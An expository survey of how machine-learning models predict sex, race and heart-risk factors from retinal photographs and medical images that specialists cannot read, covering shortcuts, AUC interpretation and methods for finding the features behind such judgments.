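# AI judgments that rely on concepts humans do not possess

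## What it means for a machine to judge by a concept people lack

Engineers who build a machine-learning system give it many examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings until its outputs match those answers. The engineers do not specify which properties of an example to use. The system often relies on familiar properties, but occasionally it judges correctly on a basis that no specialist had noticed. Several such cases involve medical images, and others involve board games. They raise the practical question of whether anyone can explain the judgment to the person it affects, who is usually not a specialist.

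AI models can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, which doctors cannot do. Eye doctors take these photographs to look for disease. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes models trained on photographs from 284,335 patients to estimate risk factors for heart disease, including the patient's sex. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the model told which was which about 97% of the time. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues) reports that 26 ophthalmologists shown pairs of the same kind in 2023 picked out the man's eye 51.6% of the time, about what chance would give.

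The claim that the model uses a concept the doctors lack could mean several different things, and on some readings it would be false.

### What counts as a concept

The most workable definition of a concept comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means information that helps with some task and "unit" means that the information is minimal, with nothing irrelevant in it. For example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can find beaks on birds. A candidate concept passes their test if teaching it to another agent, human or machine, helps that agent with the task.

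Judging by a concept people lack requires more than accuracy. A feature here means any property of the input that a model's output depends on. The retinal model's output tracks sex, so the model must have features that track sex. To establish that it also has a concept, someone would have to isolate a compact part of what the model uses and show that another agent does better with it.

Other definitions of "concept" exclude from the start any that only a machine has. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues treat a concept as a function that a person writes down in advance, such as one that checks whether a side still has both its bishops. That suits their search for human ideas in the machine, but it rules out a concept nobody has thought of. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language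 models have no concepts in the human sense, only statistical clusters that reflect how words are distributed in text. This objection has some force against the word "concept" but less against the transfer test, which measures only whether a piece of knowledge is compact and whether it helps, regardless of whether it came from lived experience.

The test is still loose, because "another agent" may be a second machine. A concept that passed easily from one network to another would count even if it never reached a person.

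### Two overlapping sets

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles. One, H, represents what humans have, including their concepts, their knowledge and the abilities these give them. The other, M, represents the same for machines. A machine-only concept lies in the part of M outside H, where a model uses the concept but people do not yet have it. Their usual example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

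Machine and human concepts can overlap considerably. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues could reconstruct many standard chess concepts, at least in part, from its internal numbers. Training on human material doesn't guarantee a close match, however. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that although language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, they need not represent things in a form that breaks down into familiar concepts.

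The picture is useful, but its boundaries are imprecise. H differs from person to person, since a grandmaster has many concepts that a beginner lacks, and it grows whenever somebody learns something. The machine-only region is also mixed. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge people do not possess. They count the last two together as superhuman knowledge. Many of the chess ideas they found were old concepts combined in ways that break the usual human principles, which is probably less strange than what people imagine when they hear "a concept we lack".

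### Five situations under one phrase

At least five different states of affairs can lie behind the claim that a machine judges by something people do not have.

1. The signal is too faint for human eyes. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, ran their own model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it still got the sex right in 77.0% of them; they suggest it responded to tiny differences in brightness that people probably cannot tell apart.
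2. The signal is in plain view and nobody has noticed it. The area around the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye, is on average slightly darker in men, and Delavari and colleagues looked for this only after studying pictures of what their network responded to.
3. People can pick the thing out but have no word for it. Schut and colleagues showed grandmasters a kind of chess plan that they themselves describe only as "roughly" a matter of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, because any neat label oversimplifies it.
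4. Every part has a name, but there are too many parts to hold in mind. The team behind *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* had earlier predicted sex from a weighted combination of vessel angles, disc shape and colour readings, each of which a clinician could measure and none of which decides the matter alone.
5. There is no concept, only a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the data at hand through an accident of how somebody collected them. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, record a whimsical suggestion from ophthalmologists that the retinal model was picking up traces of mascara.

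These differences matter because they call for different remedies. If a signal is faint, an instrument can amplify it. If people have simply not noticed a feature, someone only needs to point it out. Sexing day-old chicks, for example, is reputed to require long experience, but Delavari and colleagues cite work in which novices matched professional sexers soon after a researcher explained one simple distinguishing feature to them. If a feature has no name, examples can convey it. A judgment based on a long weighted sum is harder to explain, because shortening the sum changes the judgment. If the model relies on a shortcut, the remedy is better data, because an accurate explanation would reveal that the model had learned the wrong thing.

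Shortcuts are also hard to exclude. Poplin and colleagues got the same score in two groups of patients, one British and one American, whose clinics used different cameras. This is evidence that the model did not rely on a quirk of one camera, but the evidence is weaker because the model trained on photographs from both sources. The result also doesn't rule out mascara, which would mark women's photographs in either country. How the camera frames the eye may also matter. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that the performance of standard image models on retinal photographs changes when researchers standardise the size of the field of view and the position of the retina within it.

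A single model can be in several of these situations at once, and the retinal models probably are. Dieck and colleagues found a visible difference in the angle between certain veins, explained it in an online tutorial and gave people 50 practice images. People then scored 54% on average, compared with 82.9% for the network. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must use further features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

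*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes scientific hypotheses that merely seem alien from concepts that humans are incapable of representing. Such a hypothesis becomes ordinary science once somebody formulates it, but such a concept would stay out of reach however well it was explained. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took the hopeful view that the machine's extra chess knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their evidence supports this for the concepts they taught to grandmasters. But they had first discarded candidates that failed to help a second AI system, and the finding might not hold for those.

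### Where a network keeps what it uses

A neural network is a sequence of mathematical operations, called layers, on lists of numbers. For a photograph, the input is the list of its pixel values. The first layer turns that list into a new one, the next turns the new list into another, and the last produces an answer, such as 0.8 for "male". The layers contain adjustable settings, 22 million of them in the network that Poplin and colleagues used, which start out random. Training compares the network's answer for an image with the correct one, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for many images. The lists between the input and the answer are the network's internal numbers, and researchers look there for any concepts the model has.

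All the information in those lists was already in the photograph. As McGrath and colleagues note, a fixed calculation can make information easier to get at but cannot create it. The ophthalmologist can start from the same picture as the network but lacks the transformation that makes the answer accessible.

Researchers test whether a network represents a familiar concept by fitting a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the network's internal numbers. In the bishop example, McGrath and colleagues labelled chess positions 1 if the side to play had both bishops and 0 if not. They then fitted a weighted sum of AlphaZero's internal numbers to predict the label, and scored it on positions they had held back. They ran the same procedure on the raw board input and on an untrained network. If the probe does badly in both of those cases but well deeper in the trained network, training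 has made the concept easier to read from the internal numbers.

The weights in such a sum form a concept vector, a direction in the space of internal numbers that represents the concept. In an invented network with only three internal numbers, the vector might be (0.8, 0, −0.6). An input with internal numbers (2, 5, 1) scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so the concept is present. An input with (1, 5, 3) scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0, so it is absent. The middle number has no effect because its weight is 0.

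Researchers must name a concept before they can probe for it, so probes cannot find a concept nobody has. Schut and colleagues therefore searched first for vectors that separate the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it passed over, and then asked what each vector stood for. Both approaches assume that concepts lie along straight directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence for it, and they accept that it may cause them to miss some concepts. Probes also show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so the rest of the network may not use the information a probe detects.

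### How to read an AUC

Most scores in this field are AUCs. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives three men's eyes "male" scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two women's eyes 0.6 and 0.2. The man has the higher score in five of the six possible man-woman pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

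An AUC measures how often a model would pick the man's eye from a pair containing one man's and one woman's, while accuracy is the share of people it classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on a chosen cut-off and is usually the lower figure. Korot and colleagues' model, for example, had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Even specialists confuse the two. Delavari and colleagues cite 77.9% as the accuracy of the earlier combination of vessel angles and colours, but *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, by the team that produced the number, reports it as an AUC. The results of Delavari and colleagues' own test of ophthalmologists can be fairly compared with an AUC, because the ophthalmologists had to choose the man's eye from a pair.

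### Explaining to whom, and for what

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to know how the model works in general, why it gave this output, or why anyone should act on it. For the retinal model, a general account would list the features it uses and describe how it combines them. An explanation of one output might mention the dark area around the disc in that photograph. A justification has to show that it is reasonable and fair for people to rely on the output.

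An explanation for a judgment and evidence that it is reliable can each exist without the other. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments from medicine, including the case of radical mastectomy. Surgeons had a clear explanation for preferring it: removing as much tissue as possible should make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed this theory to be false. Good trials can also support a treatment or model whose workings nobody understands. It is a separate question whether the people affected may ask for more than a good test record.

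A right to explanation legally entitles a person affected by an automated decision to learn the reasons for it from whoever made it. Laws differ on which decisions they cover and how much the decision-maker must reveal.

The audience matters as much as the request. An explanation for experts can rely on their years of training. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because such players can learn a new pattern from examples alone, without words for it. A lay-intelligible explanation is one that a person with no special training can use to anticipate or dispute the judgment. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) worry about lay people in particular, since opaque technologies tend to deepen social divides. They propose that language models should teach their users in conversation, adapting to what each person already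 knows, instead of leaving researchers to inspect the model's internals. They concede that this may miss important behaviour, especially in a model that deceives.

Expertise does not always help. Delavari and colleagues gave 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs the same 15 minutes of training as the ophthalmologists, and both groups then scored about 66%. So lay people can learn part of what separates men's eyes from women's. But they would still order one pair in three wrongly, so they are poorly placed to dispute the judgment of a model that gets three pairs in a hundred wrong.

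## What models read in medical images that specialists cannot

The network that distinguishes men's eyes from women's came out of research on heart disease. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar facts, but medical records often lack some of them. Poplin and colleagues cite a registry of heart patients in which fewer than 30% of records had all the data needed to calculate a ten-year risk score, mostly because there was no cholesterol test. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap to take and shows blood vessels directly, so the researchers tried to predict risk factors from the photograph alone.

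The researchers trained the networks on retinal photographs from two sources. UK Biobank, a British health study, contributed 48,101 volunteers, most of them white and without diabetes. EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease, contributed 236,234 patients, most of them Hispanic. The researchers then tested the networks on 13,025 other people from the same sources. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues reported the results in the journal version, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2018). The AUC was 0.97 for sex, 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for major cardiac events. The average error was 3.26 years for age and 11.23 mmHg for systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading.

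The network's average errors should be compared with the errors from guessing the group average for everyone. For the British volunteers' ages, that guess would be off by 7.06 years on average, and the network cut the error by more than half. For systolic pressure, guessing the average gives an error of 14.57 mmHg, which the network reduced by less than a quarter. For body mass index, the reduction was only 9%. The network's blood pressure estimates also stopped rising at about 150 mmHg, so it underestimated the patients with the highest readings. Its results were strong for sex and age, and moderate to weak for the rest.

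### Other eyes, other clinics

Several groups have repeated the sex prediction under very different conditions. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar, all taken at one site with one type of camera. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. Korot and colleagues, clinicians who wrote no code, trained their model with an automated Google service. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used whatever photographs a hospital eye department in Bern had on file, including blurred ones and ones of badly diseased eyes. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy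 using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) included only patients with diabetic eye disease, and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease so that the network could not use those differences.

| Study | Whose eyes | Photographs used for training | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | British volunteers, American screening patients | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
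| Gerrits and colleagues | Qatari volunteers | under 12,000 | 0.97 (four photographs per person) |
| Betzler and colleagues | Adults over 40 in Singapore | 137,511 | 0.94 per person, 0.87 per photograph |
| Korot and colleagues | British volunteers | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Munk and colleagues | All patients of a Swiss eye department | 102,720 | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues | American patients with diabetic eye disease | 2,071 | 0.75 |

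The finding holds on three continents, but the 0.97 score came from good photographs of mostly healthy eyes. The two lowest scores probably have different causes. Munk and colleagues had plenty of data but poor photographs, while Delavari and colleagues had very little data. The disease itself does not seem to have lowered the Delavari group's score much, since their earlier network, trained on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, had scored only 0.73.

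Korot and colleagues also tried their model on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital, where its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Nearly all of the loss came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was right for 69.4% of those eyes and for 85.4% of the others. This is useful evidence against a camera shortcut. A model that depended on some trace of the camera should have done badly on all the Moorfields photographs, which came from a different camera, and disease at the fovea should have made no difference. (Korot and colleagues do warn that some patients may appear in both sets, since both are British and anonymous.)

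Hiding parts of the eye has a similar effect. Betzler and colleagues found that the AUC dropped to 0.69 on 649 photographs that missed the optic disc. Munk and colleagues sorted 260 predictions by hand according to whether the disc and the central retina were clearly visible. Their network was right in 145 of 206 cases when they were and in 25 of 54 when they were not, which is no better than chance, though 54 cases are too few to distinguish a weak signal from none. Both results still suggest that the information lies in the eye itself, even though the exact features are unknown.

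One unusual case in Korot and colleagues' data bears on the mascara suggestion. For one person in the test set, recorded sex and genetic sex differed, and the model's answer matched the genetic sex. One photograph is weak evidence, but more cases like it could settle the question.

### Heart risk, or age and sex again

The cardiac result attracted more medical interest than the sex result, and it is much harder to interpret. Poplin and colleagues' network ranked people by their risk of a major cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone. Age and systolic blood pressure each give 0.66 on their own, and sex gives 0.57. Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking together give 0.72, and adding the photograph raises that to 0.73. Adding the photograph to SCORE, a European risk calculator, leaves its AUC at 0.72. Only 105 of the British test volunteers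 had a major cardiac event within five years, so the margins of error are wide enough to cover the whole difference between the photograph and age alone.

An age estimate accurate to within about three years gives a network most of the information it needs to predict heart attacks with an AUC of 0.66. The network may also have detected something else in the vessels, but we can't tell from the AUC whether it did or whether it only combined a good estimate of age with a little information about blood pressure.

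Gerrits and colleagues devised a test for this kind of indirect prediction. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average. Their network appeared to estimate testosterone from the retina with an R² of 0.54. But men have far more testosterone than women, so a network could do well by identifying a person's sex and giving a typical value for that sex. The researchers therefore trained one network only on women and another only on men, and the R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. The smaller training sets do not explain the drop, because a network trained on a random half of all the data still reached 0.48, and single-sex networks predicted age about as well as before. The original network had in effect been predicting sex, and a simple formula that used only age and sex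 predicted testosterone more accurately.

The network did better on blood pressure, where it beat the simple formula. Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina holds some information about blood pressure beyond what age and sex provide. But R² fell from 0.40 for everyone together to between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger age groups, and to 0.04 in people over 50, for whom doctors most want a heart risk estimate. Each group had only about 150 people, and R² tends to fall anyway when the people compared are more alike.

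Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, used 42 measurements to score the eyes of 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine). Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57, but only because 69.5% of the men smoked and 15.1% of the women did. Within each sex, the difference disappeared. In such a population, guessing that every man smokes and no woman does would predict smoking with an AUC of about 0.78 (counting ties as half), higher than the 0.71 that Poplin and colleagues obtained from photographs in Britain. Their network may not have relied on sex in this way, since smoking differs much less between the sexes in some countries than in others, but an AUC for smoking can't be interpreted without knowing how well sex alone predicts smoking in the same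 population.

This also matters to patients. A person who hears that a retinal photograph shows a raised risk of heart attack will naturally assume that the doctor has found damage to the blood vessels. If the network mostly estimated age, an honest explanation would be that the result mostly reflects the patient's age, which the patient already knows and cannot change.

More recent work covers more conditions and richer images. The review *Color Fundus Photography Analysis* (2026) compares retinal models for conditions that include heart attack, chronic kidney disease and Parkinson's disease. *VAMPIRE* (2025) describes a method for predicting cardiovascular risk factors from OCT angiography, a scan that maps the small blood vessels of the retina in depth. But according to the same paper, blood tests remain vital, and leaving them out notably reduces the accuracy of a risk estimate. Poplin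 and colleagues had hoped that photographs might one day replace some of those tests. Gerrits and colleagues' results for cholesterol and other blood fats gave little support to that hope, with an R² of 0.05 at most, although many of their participants were taking drugs that alter the levels. High blood pressure has also been difficult to detect. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) cites a model that detected it from the pattern of retinal vessels with an AUC of 0.65, which was better than the same model's result from whole photographs.

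Evaluations of a retinal heart score need to measure how much it improves prediction beyond age and sex, which any clinic can obtain by asking. The score's overall AUC does not measure that improvement.

### Race from X-rays

The most thoroughly tested case outside the eye concerns race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, mainly from three large American collections of chest X-rays. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different collection. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, hand and neck X-rays, and, less accurately, mammograms.

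Radiologists believe that they cannot identify a patient's race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues call this a "widely held, but tacit, belief". The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the retina, where researchers tested ophthalmologists.

The obvious explanations did not account for the networks' accuracy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove that information, but the networks still scored about 0.95.

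They then degraded the images in various ways to find out where the information was. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes, and the networks' performance held up until the images were badly degraded. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and leaves edges and fine texture. Performance stayed high even after no recognisable structure remained and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Blurring did more harm, lowering the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels made almost no difference, and a trace of the signal remained at 4 by 4.

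In most cases, the models predicted nearly as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had marked as most important, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or above. They concluded that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions, whether by location, level of detail or known differences between the groups.

The AUC fell to 0.75, however, when the training data had disease equally common across the racial groups. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which could lower the score by itself. But disease may also contribute more than the 0.61 for diagnostic labels suggests, because an X-ray shows how severe a condition is and a label records only whether the patient has it.

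### The shortcut explanation

Chest X-ray models have exploited shortcuts before. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, because some hospitals had many more cases than others. Testing a model on images from a new hospital usually exposes this kind of shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues' networks lost little performance in such tests, and they still performed well when trained on images from a single machine or site.

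But a shortcut can work across many hospitals if they share the practice behind it. For example, staff may X-ray some patients standing and others in bed. If the proportions differ by race everywhere, the difference will appear at each hospital, even among images from a single machine. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined acquisition parameters, the technical conditions under which staff take an image. Lotter concluded that these conditions influence the prediction of race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, a model's tendency to label sick patients in some groups as healthy. If the correction helps with diagnosis, at least part of what the models had picked up came from how staff took the images, though patients' bodies may still supply some of the signal.

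In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each x-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. This removed the spatial layout of the anatomy, but the counts were still enough to identify race. The result fits the shortcut explanation, since exposure and processing change the balance of greys, but does not prove it, because the build of the chest changes the balance too.

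Heart ultrasound shows most clearly how a shortcut could work. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Their Stanford network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 in Los Angeles. Race was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 in Los Angeles. When they adjusted the training data so that men made up the same share of white and non-white patients, the network predicted race with an AUC of only 0.57. As they skewed the data until all the white patients were men and all the others women, the AUC rose towards 0.84, the score for predicting sex. Skewing the racial mix by sex or age had almost no effect on predictions of sex or age, so those predictions did not depend on race in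 the same way.

The experiment proves that a network can score highly at predicting race by detecting something else. It does not establish whether the X-ray networks did so, and Duffy and colleagues decline to extend their result to other kinds of image. They add that hearts are known to differ with age and sex, though clinicians do not normally judge either from an ultrasound. Predicting sex from heart ultrasounds therefore relies on differences that specialists already recognise in general terms, which makes it less mysterious than predicting it from retinal images.

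Duffy and colleagues also mention earlier work that predicts demographic facts from medical waveforms, a category that includes electrocardiograms. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, report that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are routine measurements such as pulse and temperature. Staff can see every number the routine measurements produce. The pattern could come from differences in illness, in treatment or in how well the measuring devices work, and the prediction alone does not show which.

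By May 2024, American regulators had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can simply remove racial information from the images, because it was so hard to locate. They recommend checking how each model performs for each group.

### What a test score can establish

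In all these studies, researchers pick a fact about the patient, train a network to predict it from an image, and test the network on people it was not trained on. A score far above chance on thousands of these people shows that the image contains information about that fact. Luck cannot produce an AUC of 0.97 on that many people, and the ophthalmologists' failure at the same task is not evidence that the information is absent.

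A low score establishes much less than a high one, because a model can miss information that the images contain. Korot and colleagues could not predict age with their automated service, although Poplin and colleagues had predicted it to within about three years from the same British collection. The service could only sort photographs into categories, so it was poorly suited to estimating a number.

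A network's accuracy also doesn't show which feature it uses. Researchers name the target, but the network may compute something quite different, as the testosterone predictor did. Two networks with the same AUC could use different features, especially when the information is spread as widely as it is in the chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues could remove almost any part and the rest was still enough for the prediction.

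A network that can predict race from medical images may not have a single, compact concept of race that could be isolated. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and people in different categories differ in many small ways, including their health, their build and the care they receive. A network could add up dozens of these weak differences and be right nearly every time, even if none of them identified race on its own.

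## The search for the features behind a hidden judgment

If a network tells men's retinas from women's by adding up many weak differences, explaining its answer requires finding those differences first. Some methods only locate the parts of an image that matter, while others produce a description that a person could check in a new photograph. Retinal sex prediction is a good case for comparing these methods because ophthalmologists cannot do the task unaided and so had no ready explanation to confirm.

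### Maps of the parts that matter

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, usually by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Poplin and colleagues published such maps with their result on predicting sex, but Dieck and colleagues complained that the maps highlighted nothing specific except the fovea and the optic disc. *Futuristic Variations and Analysis in Fundus Images Corresponding to Biological Traits* (2023) likewise reports that a later sex classifier relied mostly on the area around the disc.

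Dieck and colleagues made a cruder map that works for any network. They moved a grey square across each of 120 photographs, centring it on each pixel in turn, and recorded how much the network's score changed. A large change means the square had covered something the network used. The effect was strong around the disc in 80% of the photographs and at the centre of the macula (the area around the fovea) in about half.

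The map would look much the same whether the network used the disc's size, shape or colour, or the blood vessels that branch out from it, so the location explains only a small part of the judgment. Dieck and colleagues therefore had to work through the possibilities by hand. They drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions of the boxes overlapped heavily between the sexes. They noticed the vessel angles only after looking at hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores.

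Dieck and colleagues also tested whether the network identified sex from a patchwork of light-sensitive cells in the retina. Women usually have two X chromosomes, only one of which is active in any given cell, so these cells might form a patchwork in women that men lack. People with Turner syndrome are female but have a single X chromosome, and therefore no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have mistaken them for men. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis.

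Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, demonstrate another weakness of saliency maps using age, a feature everyone can recognise. They trained a network to estimate age from police photographs and made a saliency map for one face. The map highlighted almost everything, because age affects nearly every part of a face. They add that even a selective map omits the direction of the effect. For example, a map that highlights a cat's whiskers does not show whether longer whiskers would make the animal look more or less like a dog.

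Another approach is to restrict from the start what the network can use. A BagNet scores many small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, so a researcher can see which patches counted towards "male" and which towards "female". Ilanchezian and colleagues applied this design to retinal sex prediction in 2021 (cited in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, 2023). In *This actually looks like that* (2024), a model built on a BagNet used patches only 33 pixels wide to detect drusen, which are fatty deposits under the retina, and performed about as well as standard networks.

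The size of the patches also limits which features a BagNet can use. The angle between two veins that spread across the whole picture does not fit into a small patch, so the model has to use local features, such as a colour, a texture or the width of a vessel. But a person still has to look at the highest-scoring patches and work out what they have in common.

### Measuring features that already have names

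Without using the network, researchers can also test how well familiar features predict sex. In 2020 Yamashita and colleagues photographed the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers, 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of about 26.

They combined their measurements of colour, disc and vessels by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). With many measurements and few people, such a formula can fit chance patterns in the sample, so they added a penalty for large weights. They tested the formula on each eye in turn, after fitting it to all the others.

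The best formula used seven variables, four of which described colour. Two were the green and blue brightness on the side of the disc nearer the temple. The other two were values of a "tessellation index", which is an area's red brightness divided by the sum of its red, green and blue brightness. An area with red, green and blue values of 150, 75 and 25, for example, scores 0.6. The remaining three variables were how oval the disc is, the path of the main artery and the angle of its upper branch.

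The abstract calls the formula's score of 77.9% a "discrimination accuracy rate", but the team's later paper, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, describes it as an AUC. The arithmetic supports the later description, because no number of correct answers out of 112 eyes gives 77.9% (87 would be 77.7% and 88 would be 78.6%). As an AUC, the score can't be compared directly with the 82.9% accuracy of Dieck and colleagues' network.

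Dieck and colleagues replied to the paper by Yamashita's group in one with the same title. Both groups arrived at vessel angles, but by different routes. Yamashita's group knew of earlier research on the shape of women's eyes, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together, while Dieck's group came to the vessels through their maps. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the angles differ between the sexes.

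The two groups disagreed about colour. Dieck and colleagues had processed their photographs to increase contrast, which evened out the colours, and then found no colour difference between men and women. Their network still reached 82.9%, so a network can apparently do well without much of the information in Yamashita's formula. But its predictions for processed and unprocessed photographs overlapped little, which Dieck and colleagues took as a sign that colour is informative too. The features a network relies on may therefore depend on how researchers prepare the images.

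This shows a general problem with measuring known features. Yamashita's formula predicts a person's sex rather than the network's answer, and a feature can differ between men and women even if the network doesn't use it.

Yamashita's group explains the gap between their formula and the networks differently. *Three-year changes* argues that no single feature separates the sexes well and that the networks succeed by combining a great many. The group followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren from age 8.5 to 11.5 and took 54 measurements of each eye every year. At 11.5, only five of the 54 differed significantly between boys and girls, and even those overlapped, yet all 54 together gave an AUC of 0.73. The AUCs in the three earlier years were 0.56, 0.46 and 0.66. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, which suggests that a sample of this size produces a lot of noise, although the group suggests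 that changes at puberty may have caused the drop.

The group's masculine-to-feminine score for the Kumejima islanders distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.804. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) named this score the "fundus sex index" and tested whether it measures some physical trait that varies within each sex as well as between them. Its correlation with height was −0.40 overall but practically zero among men and among women, so the index was related to height only because men are taller. Its correlation with the length of the eyeball was −0.12 in men and −0.13 in women, so that relationship holds within each sex but accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

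In 2026 Yamashita and colleagues tested whether the index was related to disease. Women with high blood pressure averaged 0.68 and other women 0.63, while men showed no difference. Women with diabetes also scored higher, though there were only 27 of them. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they assumed that a feminine index reflects female hormones, which protect against both conditions. They offer an explanation based on menopause, but when they analysed sex, age, smoking and the diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the index.

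The paper also suggests that men who choose professions such as nursing may have more feminine retinas. Nothing in its data supports this suggestion, which illustrates the risk of giving a statistical score an evocative name. The paper is more cautious on the main question, acknowledging that the measurements may not capture all the differences between the sexes, since deep networks score 0.97.

Some of the missing information may be in the macula, where Dieck and colleagues could see no structural difference even though their maps showed an effect. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that the retina there is thinner in women, even after adjusting for the length of the eye. A thinner retina might look slightly different in a photograph, but the idea that the networks use this difference is only conjecture.

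### Changing the picture until the answer changes

Measurement can only test features that somebody has already thought of. To find others, researchers can use an image generator to alter a picture until the model's answer changes. This produces a pair of pictures that are as alike as possible except in whatever the model responds to. The researchers then ask people what is different.

The alteration has to be realistic. If software adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the score, the result usually no longer looks like a photograph. Ludwig and Mullainathan solved this with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One produces artificial pictures from lists of numbers, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After enough training, similar lists produce similar, realistic pictures. The researchers can then change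 the score by adjusting the list instead of the pixels, and every picture along the way is still a plausible face.

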